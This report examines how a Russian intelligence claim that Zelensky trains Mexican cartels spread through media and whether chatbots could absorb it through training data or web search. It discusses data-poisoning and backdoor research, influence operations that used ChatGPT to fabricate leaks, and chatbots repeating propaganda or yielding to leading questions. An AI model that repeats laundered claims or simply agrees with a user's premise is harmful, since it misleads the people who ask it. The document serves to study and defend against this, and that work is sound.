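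*Russian Claims Against Zelensky's Regime* (Smith, 2026), published by the English-language site Cuba Headlines, likewise attributed the accusation to the SVR and called the collaboration "alleged". Unlike the Russian headlines, the rest of its headline emphasized defiance of American warnings. The Spanish file name of the article's photograph closely matches the English headline, so the text is probably a translation. If so, the accusation reached this site through Spanish, although Russian outlets had already published it in English.

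ejecentral's *Rusia acusa a Zelenski de entrenar a narcotraficantes* (2026) comes closest to the claim in Gurov's report. The SVR had accused the cartels of sending fighters, the Ukrainian army of training them and officials of taking money. The Mexican outlet's headline reduces all this to Zelensky training drug traffickers. It is a normal kind of shortening, since newspapers often use a leader's name for a government, and the word "acusa" keeps the claim at arm's length. But if someone repeats the headline without its first two words, only "Zelensky trains drug traffickers" remains.

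Sputnik and Cuba Headlines published the SVR's claims in English on the same day, but it is unknown how many Americans read any of this coverage. These articles also do not show that a major American outlet adopted the claims about payments and 80 trainees as its own.

### The American journalist and the border

Gurov says an American journalist helped spread the story, but it has not been established who that was. Carlson is one possibility, since he is famous, had already accused Ukraine of supplying the cartels and mentioned the US border, but his claim concerned weapons and came twenty months before the SVR's October statement. Other American journalists had also written about Ukraine and the cartels. Bensman's opinion piece appeared in early September 2026, and three reporters at the Post published their investigation later that month. They wrote about a problem that officials take seriously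 and did not claim that Zelensky had arranged it.

Without the journalist's name, it is impossible to say what evidence the journalist offered, whether Ukraine replied, or whether the publication came before or after the SVR's statement of 20 October. If the journalist wrote in September, the figure of 80 trainees could not have come from that statement, and the SVR might instead have borrowed from the journalist. Even if the journalist did repeat the SVR, this would not show a working relationship with Russia, since anyone can read Sputnik.

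"Zelensky trains Mexican drug cartels on the US border" could mean that the training takes place there, which contradicts the SVR's account, or that he trains cartels that are active there, which fits it quite well. Carlson had described the cartels in 2025 as operating at the US border, and someone may have combined his description with the later claim about drone training.

Voloshin's remarks are another possible source of the border version. He suggested that Kyiv's "Western European handlers" could use criminal groups to create trouble on the US-Mexico border, and that this could hurt the American administration before the midterm elections. He was describing possible provocations at the border by people trained elsewhere, so a careless summary could have garbled his words as easily as the SVR's. The origin of the border version is unknown, and it may be just an ambiguous sentence in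 a newspaper.

### Does narrative laundering describe the chain?

Narrative laundering means passing a claim through a chain of outlets until its origin is hidden and it looks independently confirmed. *Infektion's Evolution* (2023), by Clemson University researchers Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, describes three stages borrowed from money laundering. In placement, someone introduces the claim, often through an anonymous account or an obscure outlet. In layering, other outlets repeat it and cite one another, making its origin harder to find. In integration, genuine journalists, politicians or influencers repeat it to their own audiences.

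The paper's title refers to a Soviet campaign of the 1980s. In 1983 the Indian newspaper Patriot printed an anonymous letter claiming that the United States had created the AIDS virus. Two years later the Soviet weekly Literaturnaya Gazeta repeated the claim and cited Patriot, so it looked like an Indian discovery to Soviet readers. The story later reached news media around the world.

The early spread of the SVR's October statement is better described as ordinary state propaganda than as an example of this pattern. The agency published the claim under its own name, and most outlets that carried it named the agency in their headlines. Readers of Calibre800 or ejecentral could see that Russia was accusing its wartime enemy and discount the claim accordingly.

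Later coverage shows some signs of layering. Izvestia's summary omitted the SVR and presented an American investigation as fact. Voloshin attributed the central claim to American law enforcement, and Vesti reported this as his observation. A reader who sees only one of these sentences will think the information comes from the United States. Literaturnaya Gazeta achieved a similar effect by citing Patriot, but in these cases nobody has produced an American document or official to cite.

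Web addresses can also hide an origin. Sputnik Brasil publishes under a domain that means roughly "Brazil news" and does not include the word Sputnik. RT's Russian site links to its English edition at a domain that spells "rtnews" backwards. Visitors can identify the owners from the branding on the pages, but someone who sees only a list of links might not recognise them. The unfamiliar names may have a practical purpose, such as getting around blocks on the usual domains, and do not prove an intent to deceive.

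Whether the story ever reached integration depends largely on how Gurov's unnamed journalist presented the SVR's claims to an American audience. It would be a good example of integration if the journalist treated the claims as independently established, but not if he or she reported that Russia had made an accusation.

Carlson's weapons claim fits somewhat better. The rumour was already circulating when Carlson, a well-known American, repeated it without evidence, and Russian media then cited it as a Western claim. The fit is weakest on placement, because Veridica does not establish who started the rumour about Mexican cartels. The BBC's reporting on a network of fake arms dealers shows that people who were probably Russian had manufactured evidence for similar stories, but it does not show that they invented this one.

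### The Latin American operation that OpenAI exposed

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed a clearer case of a hidden Russian origin on 8 October 2026, twelve days before the SVR's statement. It said it had banned accounts belonging to a Russian influence campaign in Latin America. The Record, in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (October 2026), reported that the operators ran a front research centre in the region, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to fabricate documents that they passed off as leaks, and some of their claims spread widely enough for officials to deny them.

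Radio Svoboda, the Russian service of the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, reported in *«Темная Кларк» Кремля* ("The Kremlin's 'Dark Clark'") that Russian intelligence services wanted to set Latin America and Ukraine against each other. They invented a female spy to do this and used ChatGPT as a kind of digital secretary.

This operation matches the laundering model much more closely than the SVR's press release does. A supposedly independent research centre and a leaked document conceal who is making the claim, and local employees who believe in their work can defend it. The official denials show that the claims had spread beyond the operators' own channels, although a denial can also bring a story to people who had missed it.

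The campaign shared an aim with the cartel story, since both could damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, but there is no evidence that the same people were behind both. Radio Svoboda's tags for its article include Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Ecuador and Peru, but not Mexico. The campaign's operators relied on ChatGPT to produce and manage their propaganda, and OpenAI could stop this by closing accounts. It had no such control over the cartel story, which the SVR could publish without ChatGPT.

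## Whether models could have learned the story in training

The SVR published its claims about drone training on 20 October 2026, too late for the training data of the models that most people were using in November. The 2024 and 2025 versions of the cartel story were online early enough to be included. However, most online material never enters a model's training data, and a model does not necessarily repeat what it was trained on.

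### From web page to weights

Before a model can learn from an article, a crawler has to copy it. Many developers get their copies from Common Crawl, a small nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and gives the archive away. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, quotes Common Crawl's main crawl engineer, who calls the archive's share of the web "very, very small". Large developers also run their own crawlers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists text from Common Crawl alongside pages that the company's crawler, GPTBot, collected until about May 2026.

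Filters then discard most of the copied text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the losses by running simulated copies of Common Crawl pages through the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training set. Simple rules about things like length, repetition and blocked addresses let 29 per cent of the pages through. A language filter kept 40 per cent of those, and a quality filter kept 47 per cent of what was left, so about 5.5 per cent of the original pages survived. The language filter accepts only English, so it would reject a Russian or Spanish article about Zelensky and the cartels. OpenAI trains on many languages, so its losses at that step are probably smaller.

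Developers also remove duplicates, which works against propaganda that relies on copying. If a hundred sites carry the same text, only one copy may remain. Translations and reworded versions are more likely to remain because they don't match the original.

A developer can also exclude whole sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, reports that its developers removed the Pravda network and domains under European Union sanctions. OpenAI's summary mentions filtering for quality and safety and a list of sites that persistently infringe copyright, but no list of propaganda sites. The general filters may still catch some propaganda sites.

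Text that survives all this still has to affect the model. Graf and colleagues trained small models, the largest with 1.3 billion weights, on data that included some text favouring one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. This text made up between 0.001 and 0.1 per cent of the data and shifted the models towards the favoured company. Instruction tuning, a later stage of training on example conversations that turns a raw model into an assistant, weakened the effect. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of it and the two largest less than 15 per cent. Commercial models are far larger, and nobody can be sure that the trend continues at their size.

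Even the lowest of those doses, 0.001 per cent, is a lot of text for one news story. GPT-6 Astra's training data contains more than ten trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so that dose would be at least 100 million tokens, or 200,000 articles of 500 tokens each. The cartel story almost certainly appeared in far fewer.

The number of documents containing the claim may matter more than their share of the training data. Graf and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Souly and colleagues in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden reaction to a particular trigger, regardless of the size of the model or the dataset. A false claim about Zelensky has to compete with everything else in the training data about him, so it may need more copies than a backdoor does. But very few texts mention both Zelensky and Mexican cartels, so a modest number might be enough.

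### What DFRLab found in Common Crawl

*Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, provides the most direct evidence on propaganda in training data. DFRLab's researchers searched Common Crawl's public index for pages from the Pravda network's English-language site and compared the results with the site's own sitemap, a list of pages that helps crawlers find them.

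The archive held 37 of the site's articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab attributes the increase partly to the site's sitemap and its instructions to crawlers, which make the pages easy to collect in bulk. The site itself grew much faster than its archived part.

Forty thousand pages is still a tiny share of Common Crawl. One monthly release contains about two billion pages, so even if all the Pravda articles were in a single release, they would make up one page in 50,000. DFRLab concedes that the number is comparatively small, but says such a concentration of propaganda will "almost certainly" skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The study doesn't test that prediction.

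It does test what one older model had learned. The researchers used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. As a base model, it has had no instruction tuning and continues whatever text it receives. They typed in the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model produced the rest.

Llama reproduced text from a January 2023 RT article about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times during 2023. The researchers then tried Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian influence operation Doppelgänger. Common Crawl had nearly 10,000 pages from the site, but the model reproduced none of the content they tried. DFRLab could not meaningfully test the Pravda network, because Llama's knowledge cutoff is December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer.

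Results for Chinese material were similarly uneven, and depended on how the web pages were built. The websites of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names, load their articles with JavaScript. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run JavaScript, so it had saved empty pages, and the model reproduced no articles from them. Press releases on Glassbridge domains load without JavaScript, and the model completed one almost verbatim. It was an announcement by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN of a documentary about the Iraq War.

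### What a completed article proves

When a model continues an article nearly word for word, the text was almost certainly in its training data, since it is very unlikely to produce several identical sentences by chance. But the model wouldn't necessarily present the article's claims as true. The same base model would presumably also continue a fact-check it had memorised if given the first sentence.

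DFRLab did not ask a chatbot about the laboratories, so its result shows that Llama had memorised a piece of propaganda, but not how a chatbot built on Llama would answer. DFRLab argues that conversational models can't be tested in this way because their tuning obscures what the underlying model has learned. That is a good reason to use a base model, but people who use a finished chatbot ask it questions and rarely type in the opening of an RT article, and instruction tuning changes how the model responds to questions.

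A failed completion is harder to interpret, because models learn the content of many texts that they can't recite. Reliable Russian News may still have had some influence on Llama. DFRLab concludes from the failure that a text's presence in Common Crawl doesn't guarantee that a model is trained on it. This is surely right, given how much developers filter, but the completion test can't show at which step the material was removed, or whether it was removed at all.

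*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper in Nature by Waight, Yang and colleagues, reports six studies of whether state media affect models' answers. The researchers looked for state-coordinated media in open training data, trained models on such material, audited commercial models and compared countries. They concluded that government control of the media influences models' answers through the training data. Llama's recitation of RT is therefore probably relevant to how it answers questions. But state media produce an enormous amount of text over the years, and it is much more plausible that all that text affects a model's general slant than that one story about cartels has an effect.

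### Knowledge cutoffs and the story's dates

Llama 3.1's training cutoff is earlier than every version of the cartel story, including the SVR's April 2024 claim about recruits from American prisons. The chatbots of November 2026 ran on much newer models. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026, and Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for all four current versions of its chatbot, Claude.

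A model may have learned a little about events after its stated cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* distinguishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, from the cutoff of the training data. For Fable 5.1, both fall in June 2026. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable cutoff is February 2025, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the end of its training data in July 2025. OpenAI collected some of GPT-6 Astra's data as late as 6 August 2026, more than three months after the model's official cutoff.

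| Model | Published cutoff | Could have learned the versions of 2024 and 2025 | Could have learned the SVR's statement of 29 June 2026 | Could have learned the SVR's statement of 20 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | Yes | Unlikely | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | Yes | Unlikely | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | Yes | Unlikely | No |
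| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | Yes | Very unlikely | No |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | In part | No | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Gemini 4 | None found | Probably | Unknown | Unlikely |

The June statement is harder to judge because it came out on the 29th. A model whose data ends "in June" could have learned it only from the last day or two of that data, and GPT-6 Astra only from the small part of its data that OpenAI collected late. The October statement came too late for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which were all on the market by the end of September. It appeared eleven weeks after OpenAI collected the last of GPT-6 Astra's data. The three models were also released too early to have learned much, if anything, from The Washington Post's report of 23 September.

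No training cutoff was found for Google's Gemini 4 or for the models in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which came out in November 2026. OpenAI says its summary for GPT-6 Astra also applies to later releases in that model's lifecycle. If GPT-6.2 is one of those, its training data probably also ends in August. Otherwise, there would still have been only a few weeks to crawl, filter and train on the SVR's statement.

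Models could have learned only the older details of the story in training. The July 2025 reports about Mexican volunteers learning to fly FPV drones in Ukraine may well be in the weights of every current model. The same is true of the headline in which ZeroHedge asked whether Ukraine was training cartel mercenaries, Tucker Carlson's claim about weapons and the fact-checks that rejected it. The claims about 80 trainees, payments to officials close to Zelensky and the American discovery of the scheme all date from October 2026. If GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 mentions the 80 trainees, the number must have come from a web page or from the user.

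### Asking with search on and off

If the dates allow a model to have got the story from either training or a web search, a tester can distinguish the two by asking it the same question with web search on and then off. With search off, the answer can only come from the model's weights or the conversation. Developers who build on a model can usually decide whether it may search, and Anthropic says an organisation's administrator can disable web search.

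If a model rejects or doesn't recognise the cartel story with search off, but repeats it and links to Sputnik with search on, the false claim came from retrieval. If it repeats the story in both settings, training is a possible source, but the model may just be accepting the premise of the question. A tester can check by asking about an invented claim of the same type, such as that Zelensky trains Japanese gangsters. A model that accepts both claims equally often is probably just agreeing with the user.

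The tester should ask each question several times, in a new conversation each time. The tester should also use the same version of the model throughout, which is easier through a developer interface than in a consumer app, where the company may change the model or its standing instructions without the user noticing.

Tests without search are already routine for other purposes. Anthropic (2026) reports asking Claude Sonnet 5.5 factual questions on 41 subjects without search and marking each answer as right, wrong or declined. Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than its predecessor but also slightly more wrong ones. Models also get facts wrong that nobody has lied about, so an error with search off is not by itself a sign of propaganda in the training data.

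Better procedure can't remove one weakness in the comparison. A model that learned about cartel infiltrators in training, from the reports of 2025, may be more likely to treat the SVR's version as plausible after retrieving it. Part of the difference between the two settings would then come from training, but all of it would be counted as an effect of retrieval.

### Did anyone seed the story into the models?

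None of the models in the table with a published cutoff could have learned the SVR's October version of the cartel story in training. They could only have picked it up from the web, or from a user, while answering. Saying that the story was "seeded into AI models" suggests that somebody planted it in the training data, which is wrong for this version and these models.

Models may have learned the older versions of the story in training, but this is unproven. DFRLab showed that a model can memorise a single Russian article, and the Pravda network now has thousands of pages in an archive that OpenAI uses. As far as is known, nobody has published a completion test or a test with search turned off for the cartel story, and it is unclear whether Gurov ran either. Even a positive result would need careful interpretation, because much of what was online about cartels and Ukraine before the summer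 of 2026 came from Intelligence Online and the outlets that repeated it. A model could have learned from them that cartel members trained in Ukraine, which is probably true.

The argument from dates also does not apply to models with cutoffs after October 2026, which may learn the SVR's statement, along with whatever journalists and fact-checkers have written about it by then.

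## How a web search brings the story into an answer

The models in use in November 2026 could only have got the SVR's October claims from a user or a web search. A search has several steps, and each one can make a Russian accusation look more like an established fact.

### From question to answer

When a user asks, "Is Zelensky training Mexican drug cartels?", the model can either answer directly or search the web first. It usually searches when the question is about current events. The query it writes tends to be shorter than the question, such as "Zelensky training Mexican drug cartels". Some chatbots write several queries and combine the results.

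The search engine looks up the query in an index of pages it has already collected and gives each page a score. Companies keep their formulas secret, but a page generally scores higher if it contains words from the query, is recent, or has links from other sites. The engine returns the titles, addresses and short summaries of the highest-scoring pages.

Word matching favours the SVR's version because Sputnik's headline includes "Mexican drug cartels" and its summary mentions Zelensky. A report on infiltrators in Ukraine's International Legion is more likely to mention volunteers, Latin America and FPV drones, and may leave Zelensky out. A rebuttal would use the same words as the SVR's claims and could also rank near the top, but hardly anyone has written one.

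The model, or a separate ranking program, then chooses which pages to open. Software cuts those pages into passages and copies the most relevant ones into the model's input. Longer inputs are slower and more expensive to process, so an article may contribute only a paragraph or two. Which paragraphs are copied can affect whether the model receives a reason to doubt the story. In one passage, for example, the Russian newspaper Kommersant pointed out that the SVR had named none of the Ukrainian officials involved, and wrote that the cartels had "allegedly" paid them.

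Other passages omit the source of the claim. Sputnik Brasil supplied two summaries with its article. The longer one names the SVR near the end, but the shorter one breaks off before that point and states only that the United States has received information about Kyiv's cooperation with the cartels. The headline still mentions Russian intelligence, but a model given only the short summary would have no information about who was making the claim.

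Finally, the model writes an answer from the passages, what it learned in training and the user's question. This step determines which claims appear, whether their sources are named and how confident the answer sounds. Merging passages is risky because a sentence that combines The Washington Post's report on cartel recruitment with the SVR's claim about payments can give the SVR's claim the Post's authority.

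### One source that looks like seven

The search results below are an invented example. The pages exist, but nobody has recorded a chatbot's search that returned them in this order. *Russia's SVR*, an English article on the Belarusian site SB News, quotes the Russian news agency TASS quoting the SVR. Sustaita's *Rusia acusa a Ucrania de entrenar a cárteles mexicanos* (2026) reported the accusation the same day on the Mexican site SDP Noticias. The Insider's *Ukraine to probe suspected infiltration of its military* and Small Wars Journal's *How Cartels are Adopting Drone Tactics from Ukraine* (2026) concern the infiltrators.

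| Rank | Page | Claim | Where the claim comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sputnik | The US is probing Ukraine's links to cartels | SVR |
| 2 | SB News | US agencies learned of the cooperation; at least 80 people trained | SVR, through TASS |
| 3 | The Insider | Ukraine is investigating suspected cartel infiltrators | Intelligence Online |
| 4 | Sustaita | Russia accuses Ukraine of training 80 cartel members | SVR |
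| 5 | RT | At least 80 cartel fighters trained in Ukraine's army | SVR |
| 6 | The Washington Post | Cartels recruit fighters returning from Ukraine | Officials and a US assessment |
| 7 | Sputnik Brasil | The US is investigating Ukraine's links to cartels | SVR |
| 8 | Kommersant | Cartels paid Ukrainian authorities for training | SVR |
| 9 | Small Wars Journal | Cartel members joined the Legion under false identities | Intelligence Online, through Defense News |
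| 10 | Izvestia | A US investigation has begun | SVR |

Seven of the ten pages derive from the SVR's statement, but they come from different publishers, one of them Mexican, and are in four languages. A model that counts pages would find seven that support the claim that Kyiv and the cartels cooperate, and none that deny it. A real search in English would probably return fewer foreign-language pages, but English copies in their place would have the same effect.

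The wording can make the agreement look even stronger. According to the SVR, the Americans identified the 80 trainees. The first sentence of the SB News article says that American agencies obtained the information and cites SB News itself as the source, although the headline names the SVR. A chatbot could easily write that US investigators have identified 80 people, when no American has said so publicly.

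A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the miscounting matters. Suppose someone gives the claim about cooperation a 5 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 19, and a report like the SVR's is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One report then raises the odds to 2 to 19, or about 10 per cent. Seven independent reports would double the odds seven times, to 128 to 19, or about 87 per cent, but seven copies of one report should leave them at about 10 per cent.

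*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), a paper on how duplicated news misleads language models, cites an experiment by Schuster and colleagues in which models normally preferred institutional sources but could drop that preference when a less credible source's information was repeated. The paper recommends counting independent reports instead of relying on the reputation of outlets. Newsrooms that require two sources for a story already do this by counting two newspapers that print the same agency report as one source.

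*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) turns the idea into a test for chatbots that search. A grading model traces the support on each page cited for the main claim to its original source, which the researchers call its evidence root. The answer passes if the pages have at least two different roots. Two reporters who gathered their own facts about the same event count as separate roots, while a paraphrase shares the root of its original.

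The ten invented results trace back to three original sources: the SVR, Intelligence Online, and the people and documents behind the Post's article. All three support the claim that cartel members trained in Ukraine, although the SVR may have taken that part from the earlier reports. Only the SVR supports the claim that officials close to Zelensky took money. The test therefore has to cover each claim separately, or an answer about the payments could pass because it also cites the Post. An original source is also harder to trace when a page omits it, as Izvestia's summary omitted the SVR.

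### Leading questions

A leading question such as "Why is Zelensky training Mexican drug cartels?" can affect the search query, the choice of pages and how the model reads them.

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) separates these steps. In its experiments, models searched a collection of pages balanced between a right and a wrong answer. In some runs, the researchers suggested the wrong answer before the search began. The suggestion's effect varied widely between models. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 43.5 percentage points, and the models mostly switched to the wrong answer instead of becoming more cautious. For MiniMax, a Chinese model, the search results hardly changed, but its rate of opening pages fell by 7 points and its accuracy fell by 21.5 points. A balanced list of results would therefore not have been enough to protect it.

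The models may have gone wrong because they searched for confirmation, relied on the user's claim or tended to agree with the user, but the researchers say their design can't distinguish these causes. They also tried two remedies. Telling Qwen, another Chinese model, to open at least one page for each possible answer made almost no difference, but telling it to look for evidence against its leading answer raised accuracy by 23 points. The second instruction would probably help less with the cartel story, because so little evidence on the web specifically counters the SVR's claims.

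*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes in detail the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test of how phrasing affected four chatbots' real searches about the war. Researchers submitted 300 queries, of which a third were neutral, a third were slanted towards Russia and a third demanded material to support a fixed opinion. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 11 per cent of answers to the neutral queries, 18 per cent of answers to the slanted ones and 24 per cent of answers to the demands. ChatGPT gave nearly three times as many such sources for the demands as for the neutral queries, while Grok gave about the same number for each type.

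Part of this increase comes from a change of subject. The neutral question about recruitment was whether Ukraine had trouble finding soldiers, but the corresponding demand was for examples of men being grabbed off the street. Russian outlets often write about the second topic, so a search engine would return more of their pages even if the model had no bias. The same would happen with questions about the cartels. "Have cartel members trained in Ukraine?" should bring up the Post, and "How much did the cartels pay Zelensky's officials?" should mostly bring up the SVR, because no one else has written about such payments.

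### The language of the question

The language of the question made little difference across the five the institute tested. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each in French and German. The Russian pages cited for Spanish and Italian questions were mostly in English, so a chatbot can answer in Spanish without finding a Spanish article.

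Russian, which was not among those languages, seems to be different. In September 2026, Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor*, a project that compares AI answers across languages, asked several models the same political questions. Russian state or state-linked media appeared in the search results saved with 14 of 98 Russian answers and with none of the 98 matching English ones. The sources included RT, Sputnik and Izvestia, all of which carried the cartel story a month later.

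Policy Genome warns that a page's appearance in the search results does not necessarily mean the model read it or accepted its claims. Some of the saved lists are also incomplete, and the searches ran through an intermediary service, so an ordinary user's chatbot may get different pages. Still, a gap of 14 to zero is unlikely to be chance. Russian state media publish a large share of the news in Russian, which would explain the gap.

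If a user asks about the cartel story in Russian, the search would probably return mostly copies of the SVR's statement. A question in Spanish is more likely to turn up articles from Mexican newspapers, which have covered both the accusation and Mexico's own inquiry.

### The Global Disinformation Index study

GDI published its study of data voids on 12 October 2026, eight days before the SVR's statement. The researchers wanted an automated way to check whether chatbots repeat state propaganda on topics with data voids. They looked for claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover, turned the claims into questions, and put them to Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large.

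One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region. GDI says it had not, and that mainstream outlets had therefore reported nothing. Mistral answered yes, citing the Russian defence ministry, and included no warning. Claude also reported the ministry's claim, but added that it had found only Russian state media reports and no independent confirmation.

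Both answers count towards the study's main figure, the roughly seven in ten of each model's 128 answers that repeated a contested or false claim. "Repeated" here means that the claim appears in the answer, even if the model goes on to question it. The models differ much more in what they did next:

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
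| Share of those that presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those that flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |

Multiplying the percentages gives a better idea of how often a user would be misled. Claude presented a contested claim as true in about 20 per cent of all 128 answers, and Mistral in about 34 per cent. These rates are high, but well below 70 per cent.

The choice of topics also raises the rate, because a chatbot that finds only Kremlin-aligned pages can repeat them, contradict them without evidence or admit that it doesn't know. In an invented example, chatbots repeat false claims in 70 per cent of answers about data voids and 5 per cent of other answers. If one question in a hundred is about a data void, the overall rate is 5.65 per cent.

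A model's answers to the same question can also vary. Mistral was asked the Volnoye question eight times and gave eight different answers. In some it found no evidence that Russia had taken the village, in some it attributed the claim to Russia, with or without a warning, and in others it presented the claim as fact. A single screenshot of a chatbot repeating the cartel story would therefore be weak evidence of what the next user will see.

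Claude searched in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so the researchers sometimes had to work out its sources from the answers themselves. Claude read more pages from sanctioned and other high-risk Russian sites than Mistral did, but based its answers on fewer state-linked sites. It could still warn about a Russian page after reading it. Mistral apparently avoided TASS, RT and Sputnik, but that did not guarantee better answers.

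The cartel story is only partly in a data void. Several reliable outlets have covered the infiltrators, but there is almost no independent reporting on the payments or the supposed American discovery. This may make it harder for a chatbot to assess than the Volnoye story, because a search for the cartels turns up respectable articles about something quite similar, while finding only Russian sources on the village is a clear warning sign.

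### Grooming or data voids?

NewsGuard argued in March 2025 that the Russian Pravda network intended chatbots to find and repeat its pages. NewsGuard's audit found that chatbots reproduced the network's narratives in 33 per cent of responses, as Meduza (2025) reported. It accused the network of "infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots, meaning the material they find by searching, although Meduza's headline mentioned training data. The American Sunlight Project had concluded a month earlier that manipulating AI was probably the network's main purpose.

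Besides objecting to the audit's incomplete disclosure, the researchers at Manchester and Bern write in *LLMs grooming or data voids* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, and counted answers that repeated a falsehood together with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

For their own test, the researchers used 13 questions. Five came from NewsGuard, including one asking whether Zelensky had used Western aid to buy a mountain retreat that Hitler frequented. Three concerned well-known claims that the press had debunked, such as the claim that there were American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The other five asked about details found only in articles from the Pravda network. On 22 April 2025, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok each question eight times, which produced 416 answers.

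Only 21 answers, or 5 per cent, supported a false claim, and 34, or 8 per cent, linked to the Pravda network. Where the links appeared is more informative than how many there were:

| Type of question | Answers | Answers with Pravda links |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 |
| Well-known claims | 96 | 0 |
| Details found only in Pravda articles | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues see this as evidence for data voids, because chatbots linked to the network only when they had little else to use. If grooming had worked, they argue, the links should have appeared with every type of question. Just four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Most of the others treated the claims with some caution, but about a third presented the network's sites as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

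One weakness of the argument is that a propagandist who understood search engines would concentrate on obscure subjects because reliable sources don't cover them. Sadeghi, who works for NewsGuard, describes hostile states as exploiting such gaps in *AI and Data Voids* (2025). The researchers admit that they can't rule this out, but reply that the Pravda network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. This counts against careful targeting, but it doesn't exclude a cruder plan to publish everything and expect some of it to fill a gap.

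The study also provides less evidence about where the false answers came from than its title implies. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a falsehood, and it never linked to the Pravda network. It may have used other sites, relied on its training or made the answers up. The researchers consider invention unlikely, partly because different chatbots made the same mistakes and none produced fake web addresses, but they did not test the alternatives. They also did not test whether the network's content had reached the models' training data, a question DFRLab has since begun to examine.

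The two explanations are compatible, because a data void makes deliberate grooming more likely to work. NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Crovitz, has himself blamed data voids, in a commentary titled *'Data Voids' Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. Neither percentage can show intent, since a chatbot would give the same answer whatever a page's publisher hoped to achieve.

It is unknown whether the SVR had chatbots in mind when it made its statement about the cartels. Ordinary news coverage of the statement was enough to fill a search engine's results, without any special effort to influence AI.

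### What source filters can stop

The simplest defence is the exclusion list that GDI proposes. Software checks the address of every search result against a list of banned sites and removes any match before the results reach the model.

GDI tested this filter on Claude with a list of 191 banned sites. Banned sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. However, Claude agreed with the false or contested claim in 10 of the 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other, so the test doesn't show that the answers improved. With so few answers, a moderate improvement could have gone unnoticed. The claims may also have reached Claude through sites that were not on the list, which is why GDI calls the method only a partial solution.

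Sanctions provide a ready-made list of outlets, at least in Europe. The European Union blocked RT and Sputnik shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 and has added other outlets since. In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders (RSF), which campaigns for press freedom, asked six chatbots for news from sanctioned outlets. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied summaries, links and word-for-word excerpts, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). Gemini and Mistral's Vibe supplied the news only after repeated requests. Only Meta AI refused throughout. OpenAI said it would look more closely at the findings.

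Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that chatbots sometimes produced the summaries even after finding pages that said the outlets were under sanctions. A filter that automatically removes these outlets from search results would avoid this problem because it does not rely on the model to draw the right conclusion.

The RSF test measured whether users can get sanctioned material when they ask for it by name. Someone who requests the latest headlines from RT knows what they are getting, so the chatbot has not deceived them, whether or not the law allows it to answer. Blick ran an AFP report on the test under the headline *ChatGPT et d'autres IA ignorent les sanctions contre Moscou* (2026), which says that the chatbots "ignore" the sanctions. How the sanctions apply to chatbots was still unclear in October 2025, when Maristany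 de las Casas asked the European Commission to explain it. European sanctions would also do little for American readers, who seem to be the target of the SVR's talk of US investigators, unless companies applied the list worldwide.

Copies of sanctioned material are a bigger problem than unclear law. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes how material from sanctioned outlets stays available because the network republishes it. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, ChatGPT cited an RT article about alleged Ukrainian war crimes in answers to Italian, Spanish and German questions, but the link led to azerbaycan.com, which a filter on RT's own address would not have blocked.

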